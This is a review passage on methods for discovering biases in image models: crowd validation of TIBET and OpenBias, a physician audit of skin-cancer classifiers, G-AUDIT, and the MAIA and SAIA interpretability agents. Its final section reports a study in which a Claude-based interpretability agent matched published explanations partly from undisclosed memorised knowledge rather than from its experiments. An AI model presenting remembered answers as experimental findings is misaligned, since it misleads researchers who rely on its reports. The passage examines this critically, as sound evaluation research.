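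The overall figures imply that workers also accepted many of the random candidates. GPT-3 typically proposed about five biases per prompt, which would make 500 proposals and 500 random candidates. At a precision of 0.90, workers would have accepted 450 of the proposals. A recall of 0.54 would then mean that they accepted 450/0.54 = 833 candidates in total, including 383 (77%) of the random ones. This estimate is rough, because it pools all the prompts and depends on the average number of proposals. With four proposals per prompt, the share would be 51%. Even so, a precision of 0.90 is less impressive if workers also accepted between half and three-quarters of the random candidates.

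The low recall may also be due as much to lenient workers as to gaps in GPT-3's lists. Workers could only accept or reject the ten candidates, so even an obvious bias could not lower recall if it was missing from the list.

### Do people see the same biases?

In the first study, Chinchure and colleagues showed workers only the prompts, because GPT-3 had made its proposals without the pictures. In a second study, ten participants looked at ten random pictures for each prompt and rated the presence of each bias from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the median ratings with TIBET's bias scores and with scores calculated in two other ways. The first column below covers prompts with at least two societal biases, and the other two columns cover prompts with at least three.

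| Method | Rank correlation with people | Same strongest bias | Top-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIBET, using answers to questions | 0.51 | 75% | 83% |
| TIBET, using CLIP similarity | 0.07 | 50% | 58% |
| Matching concepts by the similarity of their names | −0.08 | 41% | 76% |

Guessing among three biases would identify the strongest one a third of the time, so 75% is well above chance. This result is also better evidence than the first study's precision, because it depends on what the image model drew. But ten pictures are a small sample. A model that drew men and women equally often would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 in about 11% of such samples.

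The study also left out incidental biases, because the researchers found people "not very reliable" at observing them. An automatic tool might be most useful for those biases, since fewer people are looking for them. To test OpenBias, 55 people gave 2,200 answers about 390 pictures, covering 15 biases. OpenBias's severity scores differed from theirs by 0.15 on average, and its most common answer matched theirs in 67% of cases. D'Incà and colleagues tested how well the system measures a bias once it has the right question, but not whether its list of questions was complete.

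### What agreement with crowd workers proves

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, TIBET's first study measured plausibility. The workers agreed that a prompt about a programmer might lead to gender bias. They would have given the same answers about an image model that generated equal numbers of men and women, so GPT-3's precision would still have been 0.90. Such agreement is useful for removing implausible proposals before anyone pays to generate images, but it is not evidence that a particular model has the bias.

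Judging proposed biases by whether people recognise them can also penalise a discovery. If a tool proposes ten real biases and workers recognise eight, its precision is 0.80. A second tool that proposes only familiar stereotypes might score 1.00, even if the model being tested has none of them. Someone who reads a prompt about a train has little reason to expect yellow trains, so the OpenBias finding could easily have counted as a mistake in a study like TIBET's first one. Chinchure and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may propose valid biases quite different from those people think of. They still want people to validate the proposals, which is safer if those people can see the pictures and the counts.

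A study of a newer system, *MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025), shows that people can recognise a bias without having to predict it. The system searches for prompts that make an image model produce unusually similar pictures. Participants compared 15 pictures from such a prompt with 15 from a random prompt and chose the less biased set. The majority chose the set from the system's prompt in only four of 40 comparisons. The difference between the system's scores for the two prompts correlated with participants' choices at 0.71. However, participants were judging the variety of the pictures and did not have to name the bias.

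### What a caption or a list leaves out

A captioner can report only what it has learned to describe. When Kim and colleagues tried Bias-to-Text on chest X-rays, the captions included nonsense such as "broken nose", and satellite pictures produced trivial phrases such as "city from the air". For photographs with artificial frost, the keywords included "window", presumably because the frost looked like a frozen pane. Someone reading that keyword might look for a bias about windows and overlook the frost. The keywords also depend on which captioner is used. In tests with known biases, all five captioners compared found "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one found "lake". Ordinary captions are also unlikely to mention the blue padding around the aeroplanes or the blur in the hospital-tag study.

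A language model that works from a prompt has a different limitation, because it proposes biases before receiving any pictures. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the prompt described a person holding a hot dog. OpenBias generated questions about the person's gender, age and activity, but these could not be answered for some pictures because they contained no person. *MineTheGap* instead compares the pictures with 15 variations of the prompt, written by a language model to cover its possible meanings. Variations that match none of the pictures well suggest what is missing. In this case they pointed to the location and to the absence of children. The method still depends on the range of variations the language model writes and on what CLIP can distinguish.

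These methods can also miss small visual details. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports 31.1% detection accuracy for OpenBias and 91.6% for its own method, which examines the pictures directly. OpenBias had no result for details such as spiky hair or a sleeve tattoo. The difference may not be the same size on other tests, because annotators had kept only pictures that clearly showed the biases being tested. Agents that revise their proposed biases after each experiment could in principle recover from a poor first list, but TIBET and OpenBias do not revise theirs.

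### Language models as judges of social bias

Language models do not always share people's judgements of social bias, so the biases they propose may miss some that people care about. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, Liu and Chu (2025) gave 12 models scenarios that people had annotated as biased, drawn from four datasets, and measured how often each model called them unbiased. The average rate ranged from 2.99% for DeepSeek-R1 to 33.04% for the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 11.57% for GPT-4o. Larger models were not reliably better. For example, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a higher rate than the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

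These rates reflect recall but not precision. A model that called every scenario biased would score a perfect 0%, so a low rate may come from good judgement or from a tendency to label too many scenarios as biased. That tendency matters in a system that proposes biases, because it would produce long lists of false alarms.

Models missed more biases when the question was not negative, and when the answer reflected a stereotype about a historically advantaged group, such as men. A system that relies on a language model may therefore be better at proposing familiar, harmful stereotypes than less obvious ones, which fits GPT-3's higher recall for societal biases in TIBET. Liu and Chu also found that models tended to prefer their own explanations, so using the same model to propose biases and judge them could make the results look better than they are.

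## Skin-lesion classifiers examined by physicians

Language models and captioners can report only biases they can put into words. An image generator can show a change that alters a classifier's output before anyone has named it, but a person then has to identify what changed. For medical images, that person also has to know whether the change should matter. Two dermatologists did this for five skin-cancer classifiers.

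### Searching for a direction

An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Earlier research found that an attribute such as age often corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so moving a vector in that direction makes the person in the picture look gradually older. Researchers usually find such directions from labelled pictures. In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, Li and Xu (2021) instead search for a direction that changes a classifier's output, without choosing the attribute in advance.

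For a trial direction, their method generates a row of pictures, runs the classifier on each, and calculates

loss = −log( average of |p(i+1) − p(i)| )

where p(i) is the classifier's probability for picture i. Suppose five pictures in a row receive 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average change is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. If the probabilities only alternate between 0.50 and 0.51, the average change is 0.01 and the loss is 4.61. The method repeatedly adjusts the direction to lower the loss, while the generator and the classifier stay fixed.

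On its own, this search would tend to find the attribute that the classifier is supposed to recognise. For a gender classifier, it would produce a row of faces that change from male to female. Li and Xu therefore penalise the search direction for overlapping with the direction of that attribute. The penalty is zero when the two are at right angles. Users can add known biases to the penalty so that the search looks for a different one. The method needs labelled examples to find the directions of the intended attribute and the known biases, but none for the unknown bias.

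The method finds a direction but doesn't label it, so a person has to look at the row of pictures and decide, for example, that the faces are getting older. The method also doesn't judge whether the classifier should use the attribute, because Li and Xu count any attribute other than the target as biased if it changes the output. By that definition, the darkness of a skin lesion would be a bias in a melanoma classifier, although doctors also use it in diagnosis.

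One direction may also be too few. A melanoma classifier might rely on both the colour of a lesion and the marks that surgeons draw on skin, and a single row of pictures might show only the colour. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, train a generator with several "knobs". It takes a picture x, a knob k and a target probability α, and learns to produce a version for which

f(G(x, α, k)) ≈ α

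where f is the classifier and G the generator. Another network compares the pictures before and after and guesses which knob produced the change. Training penalises the generator when the guess is wrong, so the knobs come to make visibly different changes. Nobody supplies the concepts, though the developers choose the number of knobs. Even so, two signs that always appear together could share a knob, and a person still has to name what each knob does.

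### A benign and a malignant version of each lesion

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five existing classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), later published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. Two, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), came from smartphone apps. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic classifier, and ModelDerm 2018 is an early version of a system later approved for use in Europe. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition.

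All five audited classifiers are convolutional networks, an older design. HealthDay's *Performance of AI Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study with 652 physicians, in which human readers at every level of expertise outperformed a first-generation convolutional network. The cues found in the audit may therefore not carry over to newer systems.

The images showed melanomas or harmless growths that resemble them. The ISIC archive supplied 20,260 dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument, and the Fitzpatrick17k collection supplied 889 ordinary clinical photographs. For each pairing of classifier and collection, the researchers trained a separate generator, which took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. The generator had to alter pictures so that a second network, the discriminator, classified them as real and the skin-lesion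 classifier produced the intended output. It also had to be able to turn each altered picture back into roughly the original, which keeps the lesion recognisable.

For each image, the generator produced one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, not with the original. If the generator slightly blurred every image, for example, both versions would be blurred, so the dermatologists would not mistake the blur for a cue for the classifier.

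The existing technique, Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, could cause false alarms because its discriminator compared each "malignant" version with real images that the classifier labeled malignant. Training therefore favored copying anything common in those images, even features the classifier ignored. DeGrave and colleagues changed the comparison to real images of any kind.

To test the change, the researchers trained a classifier on images with no red dots, then put a red dot on every melanoma in the data for the generators. The old version of the technique altered the dot, which would have suggested that the classifier relied on it, but the new version did not. The Two4Two study lacked this kind of control. But the test covers only one artefact, and the researchers assumed, without measuring, that the classifier ignored the dot.

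### How the dermatologists described the differences

The two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, first rejected pictures with visible flaws. The researchers kept an image only if its versions passed for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical images, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Describing a set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take each dermatologist about 24 hours, not counting the screening.

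For each pair, the dermatologists said which picture looked more likely to be a melanoma and what differed between the two. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which picture that classifier had classified as malignant. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers then worked with them to group similar phrases, such as "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines", into a list of standard attributes. After that, the dermatologists could choose from the list or write something new. Lay participants in the Two4Two study judged a fixed list, so they could not have reported an unexpected attribute.

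The score for an attribute is the share of pairs in which a dermatologist noted it, averaged over the two dermatologists, who did not have to agree on each pair. If one noted pinker skin in 40% of pairs and the other in 20%, the score would be 30%. The researchers assigned a direction to an attribute only if it was at least twice as common in one kind of picture as in the other.

In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), a later account of the audit, DeGrave reports that the two physicians typically agreed on whether an attribute had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. The scores are therefore too rough for fine comparisons. They also depend on how noticeable a change is, so a faint change with a large effect on the classifier could receive a low score.

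The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each classifier agreed with each dermatologist about which picture looked more malignant. ModelDerm agreed with the dermatologists less than chance would predict on dermoscopic images, a type it was never trained on. Scanoma agreed with them most, but other classifiers were more accurate, so measuring agreement with doctors can't replace measuring accuracy.

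### Which cues mattered

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Medical relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Recognised sign of melanoma |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign of melanoma |
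| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier | Possibly sun damage, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on clinical ones | Not a usual sign, but may reveal the part of the body |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Direction depends on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |
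| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on clinical images | Unclear |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs. The classifiers thus relied partly on the signs that doctors use, but they differed more in how they used the surrounding skin. Heatmaps from three attribution methods were much less informative, showing only that a classifier might be focusing on the lesion. Similarly, highlighted regions in the Two4Two study could not separate colour from shape.

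The researchers tested one cue, tint, in a separate experiment. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by computer and recorded how the classifiers' outputs changed. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign, by up to 0.17, and Scanoma's more malignant. Both directions matched the dermatologists' descriptions. This is good evidence that tint affects these classifiers, and it doesn't depend on the image generator or on human visual judgement. But the researchers had no reliable way to edit most of the other attributes one at a time, so the evidence for those rests on the generated images.

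A similar check on brightness was inconclusive. In the 2023 preprint, the researchers suggested that the darker surrounding skin in "malignant" pictures could help explain why such classifiers do worse on dark skin, though they noted that they could not separate skin tone from lighting in the pictures. When they later changed the brightness of the images, the results varied considerably with the method. DeGrave's later account does not settle the cause.

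### Deciding which cues are spurious

A lay person could have seen that one picture was pinker than another, but would probably not have known which changes a doctor would take seriously. In one case, Scanoma wrongly classified a benign lesion as malignant because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network. The dermatologists on the team would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. *More than skin deep* (2024), an article from the Allen School at the University of Washington, where DeGrave did the research, describes such failures as reasonable. In another case, ModelDerm missed a melanoma, and the generated pictures suggested that it would have rated a lighter lesion as more likely to be malignant, whereas doctors consider darker lesions more suspicious. Only ModelDerm's error suggests a flaw in how the classifier uses pigmentation.

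Medical knowledge also changes. The preprint reported no dermatological literature that established any of the background attributes as common signs. DeGrave's later account makes an exception for brown spots, citing a study in which melanomas had sun-damaged skin around them more often than harmless moles did. Earlier work on classifiers had pointed to sun damage around actinic keratosis, another skin growth, and people made better diagnoses when they paid attention to that damage. Developers who trained a classifier to ignore brown spots might have removed a useful signal.

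Even when a cue has a real association with the diagnosis, it may be unclear whether a classifier should use it. Hair can indicate where on the body a lesion is, which may be informative, but a classifier that uses hair could fail on patients who have shaved. DeGrave describes several of the background cues as medically debatable and is unsure whether their use is desirable. The audit had only two readers, both from one specialty, so it can't show how widely other dermatologists would share their judgements. DeGrave notes that an expert in dermoscopy, for instance, might concentrate on the traditional signs in that field.

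Experts can also report only what they can see and name. Neural networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is difficult for eye doctors, so classifiers may use patterns that no physician would list. The generator also limits the findings because, according to DeGrave, it may be less likely to make geometric changes, such as altering the size of a lesion. The main results do not include size, a standard warning sign of melanoma, but this is not evidence that the classifiers ignore it.

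### Auditing the data instead of the model

Another approach is to look for risky attributes before training a classifier. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, which ranks the attributes recorded with a dataset, such as a patient's age or the year of an image. An attribute is risky only if it predicts the label and a network can detect it in the input. G-AUDIT measures these two properties separately.

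Utility is the reduction in uncertainty about the label Y from knowing the attribute A:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose half of all lesions are malignant, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Two clinics supply equal numbers of images, but 80% of the lesions from one are malignant and only 20% from the other. Knowing the clinic then lowers the uncertainty by 0.28 bits, to 0.72 bits. The published scores also include a correction for chance, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

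To measure detectability, the researchers train a network to predict the attribute from the image, then calculate how much its predictions on held-out images reveal about the attribute's true values. Where the disease affects the image, they train separate networks for benign and malignant cases, because a single network might recognise the disease and guess the attribute from that.

*Data AUDIT* (2023) had used the same two quantities to find nearly invisible artefacts in medical images. Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the ISIC 2019 training set of 25,331 images, leaving out those with missing attributes.

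| Recorded attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes describe the image rather than the patient. Height and width can indicate the type of camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions, so the networks must have detected the original size from other traces.

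A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so Drenkow and colleagues estimated how much harm an attribute of that strength could do. They added a fully detectable artificial mark to the images, trained classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. AUROC fell by about 0.2. This drop is roughly the worst case, because a real attribute may be harder to detect and its association with the disease is unlikely to reverse completely.

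G-AUDIT identifies attributes that a classifier could exploit, but it does not show whether a particular classifier does so. Drenkow and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise malignant lesions, then tested whether they could recover the recorded attributes from its internal features. They recovered the year with an F1 score of 0.98 and sex with 0.77, where 1 is perfect, although sex has almost no utility in this dataset. They point out that a classifier may encode an attribute even if the data are balanced for it. A high rank does not prove a flaw either, because some useful and detectable attributes are medically relevant.

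Drenkow and colleagues say that their method, G-AUDIT, would automatically detect risks such as watermarks and chest drains, which researchers had found by hand. It could detect them only if someone had recorded which images contained them. Hair, pinkness and brown spots were not among the attributes in the skin-lesion audit, so G-AUDIT could not rank them. The dermatologists could not see the year of an image, only its visible traces. DeGrave and colleagues suspect that the classifiers are sensitive to lighting and colour because clinics took or processed the images differently. The high ranks of year and image size are consistent with that explanation, but neither study tested it.

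## Agents that experiment on image models

In the skin-lesion audit, dermatologists described what changed between two pictures, and researchers then tested one of those changes, tint, by editing more images. A language model can attempt both jobs if it works as an agent, meaning that it can run programs, look at the results and decide what to do next. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) built an agent called MAIA on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. MAIA's successor, SAIA, also tests its own conclusions.

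### MAIA and the human experts

MAIA writes short Python programs that call tools. One tool finds the 15 ImageNet pictures that most strongly activate a chosen part of the tested model. Others generate a picture from a text prompt, edit a picture on instruction, or summarise what several pictures have in common. To limit confirmation bias, a fresh copy of GPT-4V without access to MAIA's hypotheses writes the summaries. After each experiment, MAIA revises its hypotheses and either runs another experiment or gives its answer.

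Most of the tests involved describing neurons, the individual units inside a network, by the kind of picture that activates them. Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools to describe a quarter of the neurons. They typically ran seven rounds of experiments per neuron, but as many as 39 for the hard ones. The baseline was MILAN, an older program that describes a neuron from the pictures that activate it most, without running experiments.

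Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so the researchers measured how strongly the neuron responded to new pictures that fitted each description. In ResNet-152, an image classifier, the average activation was 3.50 for MAIA's descriptions, 4.15 for the experts' and 2.99 for MILAN's. In the two other networks, the averages for MAIA's and the experts' descriptions differed by at most 0.12.

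The researchers also built 85 artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, such as one that responds to dogs only if there is a leash. Crowd workers saw the correct description and two others, and chose which of the two was closer to it. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%. The 53% is best read as a tie, because the experts had described only about 21 of these neurons and ten workers judged each comparison. That makes roughly 210 choices and a sampling error of about seven points either way, though the paper reports a far narrower interval.

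MAIA's descriptions also helped people predict which images would activate a neuron. Participants read a description and picked which of four sets of pictures they thought activated the neuron. For ResNet-152, they were right 78.5% of the time with MAIA's descriptions and 66.0% with MILAN's, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Dogs and their backgrounds

Another experiment used Spawrious, a collection of computer-generated pictures of four dog breeds with a planted bias. In the training pictures each breed appears with a particular background, and in the test pictures the pairings change. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on the biased pictures, then used a standard statistical method to pick the 50 most informative of the 512 neurons in its last layer. MAIA experimented on each of the 50 and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed regardless of background. The researchers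 then trained a simple classifier on those 22 neurons, still using biased data.

| Neurons used | Number | Data for the final fit | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 512 | Biased | 73.1% |
| Most informative | 50 | Biased | 77.9% |
| Most informative | 22 | Biased | 75.7% |
| Chosen from MILAN's descriptions | 23 | Biased | 78.6% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | Biased | 83.7% |
| Most informative | 22 | Balanced | 86.5% |

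Accuracy rose by 10.6 points, but 4.8 of that came from cutting the network down to 50 neurons before MAIA did anything. The neurons MAIA chose still gave accuracy eight points higher than an equally small set chosen by the statistical method, and close to the accuracy achieved with balanced data.

Two things made the task easier than searching for an unknown bias. First, MAIA's instructions defined a spurious neuron, although Rott Shaham and colleagues never told it which correlations to expect, so MAIA was in the same position as the participants in the hospital-tag study who had been warned. Second, the dog pictures in the training data came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and MAIA generated its test pictures with version 1.5. The test pictures therefore probably resembled the training data more closely than they would have resembled photographs.

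MAIA also made mistakes that a careful experimenter would avoid. In one case it generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any real picture had, then stopped and gave a description that fitted only that picture. Its editing tool sometimes failed to replace an object as instructed. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that people still have to supervise the agent, and that its failure to find a problem is not evidence that there is none.

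### SAIA tests its own conclusion

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, addressed the premature stopping. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has much the same tools as MAIA. It looks for an attribute of the picture that raises or lowers a model's score for one kind of object, such as a vase, while the object stays present.

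In one of the paper's examples, SAIA examined a model that detects teddy bears. SAIA proposed several attributes, generated and edited pictures to test them, and concluded that the model favoured teddy bears in educational settings. MAIA would have stopped there and reported this conclusion. In SAIA, a separate language model then wrote twenty prompts for pictures of teddy bears, varying other details. Ten included an educational setting and should score high if the conclusion was right, while the other ten left it out and should score low. An image generator made the pictures, and the tested model scored them.

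The scores did not match the prediction. Pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, whatever the setting. SAIA therefore began a new round of experiments to test the hypothesis that the model responds to contact with a child. One of the teddy-bear models that Li and colleagues built relies on the presence of a young person. If that was the model in this example, the second hypothesis was closer to the truth, and the first arose because classrooms usually contain children.

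SAIA stops when the average scores of the two groups of pictures differ enough to pass a threshold that the researchers set from experience. If no conclusion passes within ten rounds, it returns the one that fitted best. Most runs end after two to four rounds. Ten rounds cost about $3 and take between 10 and 20 minutes each.

The agent starts with instructions to reveal the classifier's biases. The instructions suggest looking at settings, demographic groups, lighting and camera angle, and include two sample answers, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on a beach. They do not mention that the classifier might have no bias.

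### 130 models with a planted reliance

To find out how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known biases. They did not train them on biased data, as the hospital-tag study did. Each model joins two existing programs, one that detects the object and another that checks for the attribute. If the object is missing, the model returns a low random score. Otherwise the score for a picture x is

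O(x) if the attribute is present

(1 − α) · O(x) if it is absent

where O(x) is the object detector's own score and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the reliance. If the detector gives a bird 0.60 and the model relies on a beach, a bird in a forest scores 0.06 at α = 0.9 and 0.30 at α = 0.5.

The paper describes α inconsistently. The main text calls it a multiplication factor but associates higher values with stronger reliance. As a multiplication factor, α = 0.9 would only lower a score of 0.60 to 0.54, making the reliance weak. In an appendix, Li and colleagues label α = 1.0 "no discount", but also report that accuracy barely drops for α up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5. Only the formula above, in which α is the share of the score that the model removes, fits those results and explains why they use 0.9 as the strong setting.

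| The model relies on | Example | Models listed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red bus | 25 |
| Material | Ceramic vase | 6 |
| Setting | Bird on a beach | 33 |
| State | Open umbrella | 7 |
| Sex or age of a person, following a stereotype | Apron on a woman | 30 |
| Sex or age of a person, against a stereotype | Apron on a man | 30 |

The lists add up to 131, one more than the stated total. The 18 kinds of reliance are on five colours, two materials, six settings, the object's state, and four groups of people (women, men, the young and the old).

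This design gives exact control over the bias but limits what the benchmark can test. For most of the models, the program that checks the attribute works from a short text, so a language model can put the planted bias into words. Nothing in the benchmark resembles the blur from the hospital-tag study. Every model also has a planted bias, so the benchmark can't show how often SAIA would report a bias in a model that has none.

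### The predictiveness score

The main measure is the predictiveness score. A language model takes a description and generates ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. The researchers convert the tested model's actual scores to "high" or "low" with a threshold, then calculate

predictiveness = pictures where prediction and result agree / 20

A description with no bearing on the model would score about 0.5.

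Suppose a model gives teddy bears a high score only when a child is in the picture. The table uses invented numbers to show how well two descriptions might do.

| Description | Children in the 10 "high" pictures | Children in the 10 "low" pictures | Correct predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational settings | 7 | 4 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 0.65 |
| With a child | 10 | 1 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 0.95 |
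| Educational settings, drawn by a generator that puts children in every classroom and nowhere else | 10 | 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 1.00 |

In the last row a false description gets a perfect score, because the image generator has the same association as the person or program that wrote it. The score measures prediction rather than cause, and editing the pictures would separate the two, for instance by removing the child from the classroom and leaving everything else unchanged. SAIA can do this while forming a hypothesis, but its final test uses newly generated pictures.

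Li and colleagues found such an association in their generator, which almost always drew a man when the prompt was "a person wearing a tie". To study its effect, they varied how often the generator drew men while SAIA examined a tie detector that relies on the presence of men. SAIA identified the reliance at every setting but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men, which makes sense because an agent shown only men in ties has nothing to compare them with. In another test, they made half the calls to the generator return unrelated pictures, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials. However, random failures are easier to detect than a consistent bias, which the researchers tested only with the tie detector.

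### How well SAIA did

SAIA's predictiveness rose over successive rounds at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and approached the score of the correct descriptions. Some of that rise is to be expected, because the score is very close to the test that SAIA has to pass before it can stop. The most informative comparison is therefore with ten independent MAIA-style agents. SAIA did better than the best of their ten descriptions, even though the researchers chose that description by its predictiveness. Using a failed test to plan the next experiment seems to work better than starting again from the beginning.

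For the other measure, GPT-4 compared two descriptions, one from SAIA and one from a rival method, with the planted truth and chose the one closer in meaning. At the strong setting it preferred SAIA's in 59% to 62% of pairs, depending on the rival, and at the weaker setting it did so less often. This is a modest lead over methods that don't test their conclusions. The result doesn't show how often SAIA was right, because GPT-4 had to choose one description even if both were wrong. It also doesn't show whether people would make the same choices.

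SAIA's descriptions predicted less well for models whose bias runs against a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man, though these descriptions also improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the assumptions of the language model behind the agent. The pattern resembles TIBET's, where GPT-3 listed familiar social biases more completely than others. The measurement may also contribute to the gap, because even a correct description will predict badly if the generator draws men in aprons poorly.

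### Models with two biases

Li and colleagues built ten more models with two planted attributes each. Five required both attributes, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach, and five required at least one. The table gives the number of models, out of five.

| Model and agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required: MAIA | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Both required: SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
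| Either suffices: MAIA | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Either suffices: SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

SAIA's success rates of 80% and 20% thus come from four models and one model. The predictiveness score helps explain the difference. Suppose SAIA has found only "wooden benches". If the model requires both attributes and two of the ten wooden benches happen to be on a beach, only those two score high. The description gets (2 + 10)/20 = 0.60, which is too low, so the search continues. If either attribute is enough, all ten wooden benches score high, and perhaps one of the other benches does too because it is on a beach. The description then gets (10 + 9)/20 = 0.95, and the search ends before SAIA discovers the second bias.

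Li and colleagues suggest that this early stopping probably caused the poor result, and propose a branching search that would continue after the first success. But in their results, SAIA stopped at one correct attribute in only one of the five models, and in three it found neither. With the bench detector, for example, it settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which are often wooden. A branching search would not correct that kind of error, because the agent mistook something that accompanies the attribute for the attribute itself.

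Early stopping may matter more outside the benchmark, because a model in use can have many biases and SAIA is designed to return one description per object. Li and Xu's search over image directions handled multiple biases by letting users exclude the ones they already knew about, but SAIA has no such step.

### CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two existing models, a version of CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, which was trained for self-driving cars. For CLIP, the score was a picture's similarity to a text such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and detects cyclists best from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

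Li and colleagues checked these biases by collecting real photographs with and without each attribute and comparing the models' average scores on the two sets. They had no correct answers to check against, because nobody had planted the biases.

| Model and object | Generated pictures: with / without | Real photographs: with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
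| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Every difference is in the predicted direction, which Li and colleagues consider strong support, but some are much smaller on real photographs. The gap shrinks from 0.06 to 0.01 for wine glasses and from 0.05 to 0.02 for teachers. A small gap can matter because CLIP's scores occupy a narrow range, but a gap of 0.01 is hard to distinguish from noise without a measure of how much the scores vary.

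The gap for pedestrians is far too large to dismiss, but crosswalks may not be the cause. People on a crosswalk tend to be in full view, while people elsewhere on the street may be half hidden behind parked cars. Removing the crosswalk from the same photographs would show whether it is the cause, as cutting out the copyright tag did for the horses.

Even when a model is confirmed to rely on a feature, that reliance may not be a bias. Teachers look like other people, so a classroom may be the best evidence in a picture that someone is a teacher. But a car that detected pedestrians mainly at crosswalks would be dangerous. Li and colleagues leave it to the model's users to judge whether a reliance is a bias.

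Newer systems search image models without an agent of this kind. *SPELUNKA* (2026) uses captions and a language model to find unexpected associations in models like CLIP. It measures success by how well a feature predicts which pictures the model retrieves, which again doesn't show that the feature causes the retrieval. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches a network for concepts that influence a class but rarely appear with it in three large photograph collections. This automates part of the judgement about what is spurious, but it would miss a feature the model shouldn't use if that feature often appears with the object, as crosswalks do with pedestrians.

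### Memory, guessing and the answer key

An agent can give the right answer without learning it from its experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined this problem using an agent that studies language models. Three of the researchers had also worked on both MAIA and SAIA. The team's agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, had to explain what individual components of a language model do in six tasks that human researchers had already analysed. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

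The agent's explanations matched the published ones fairly well. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary-and-John task without letting it run any experiments, it listed the components and their functions from memory. The researchers could easily have missed this, because Claude had not mentioned the knowledge during the analysis and its answers had been imperfect. For another task, it guessed a mechanism close to the published one. The agent also relied on its experimental results, since its performance fell sharply when the researchers blended each result with a scrambled version of itself and gave the scrambled version more than 70% of the weight.

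Running experiments added little to the agent's measured score. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component but did no better overall than a system that received a fixed batch of results and answered once. The answer key was also unreliable. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but that word received the most attention in only 42% of the 150 texts checked.

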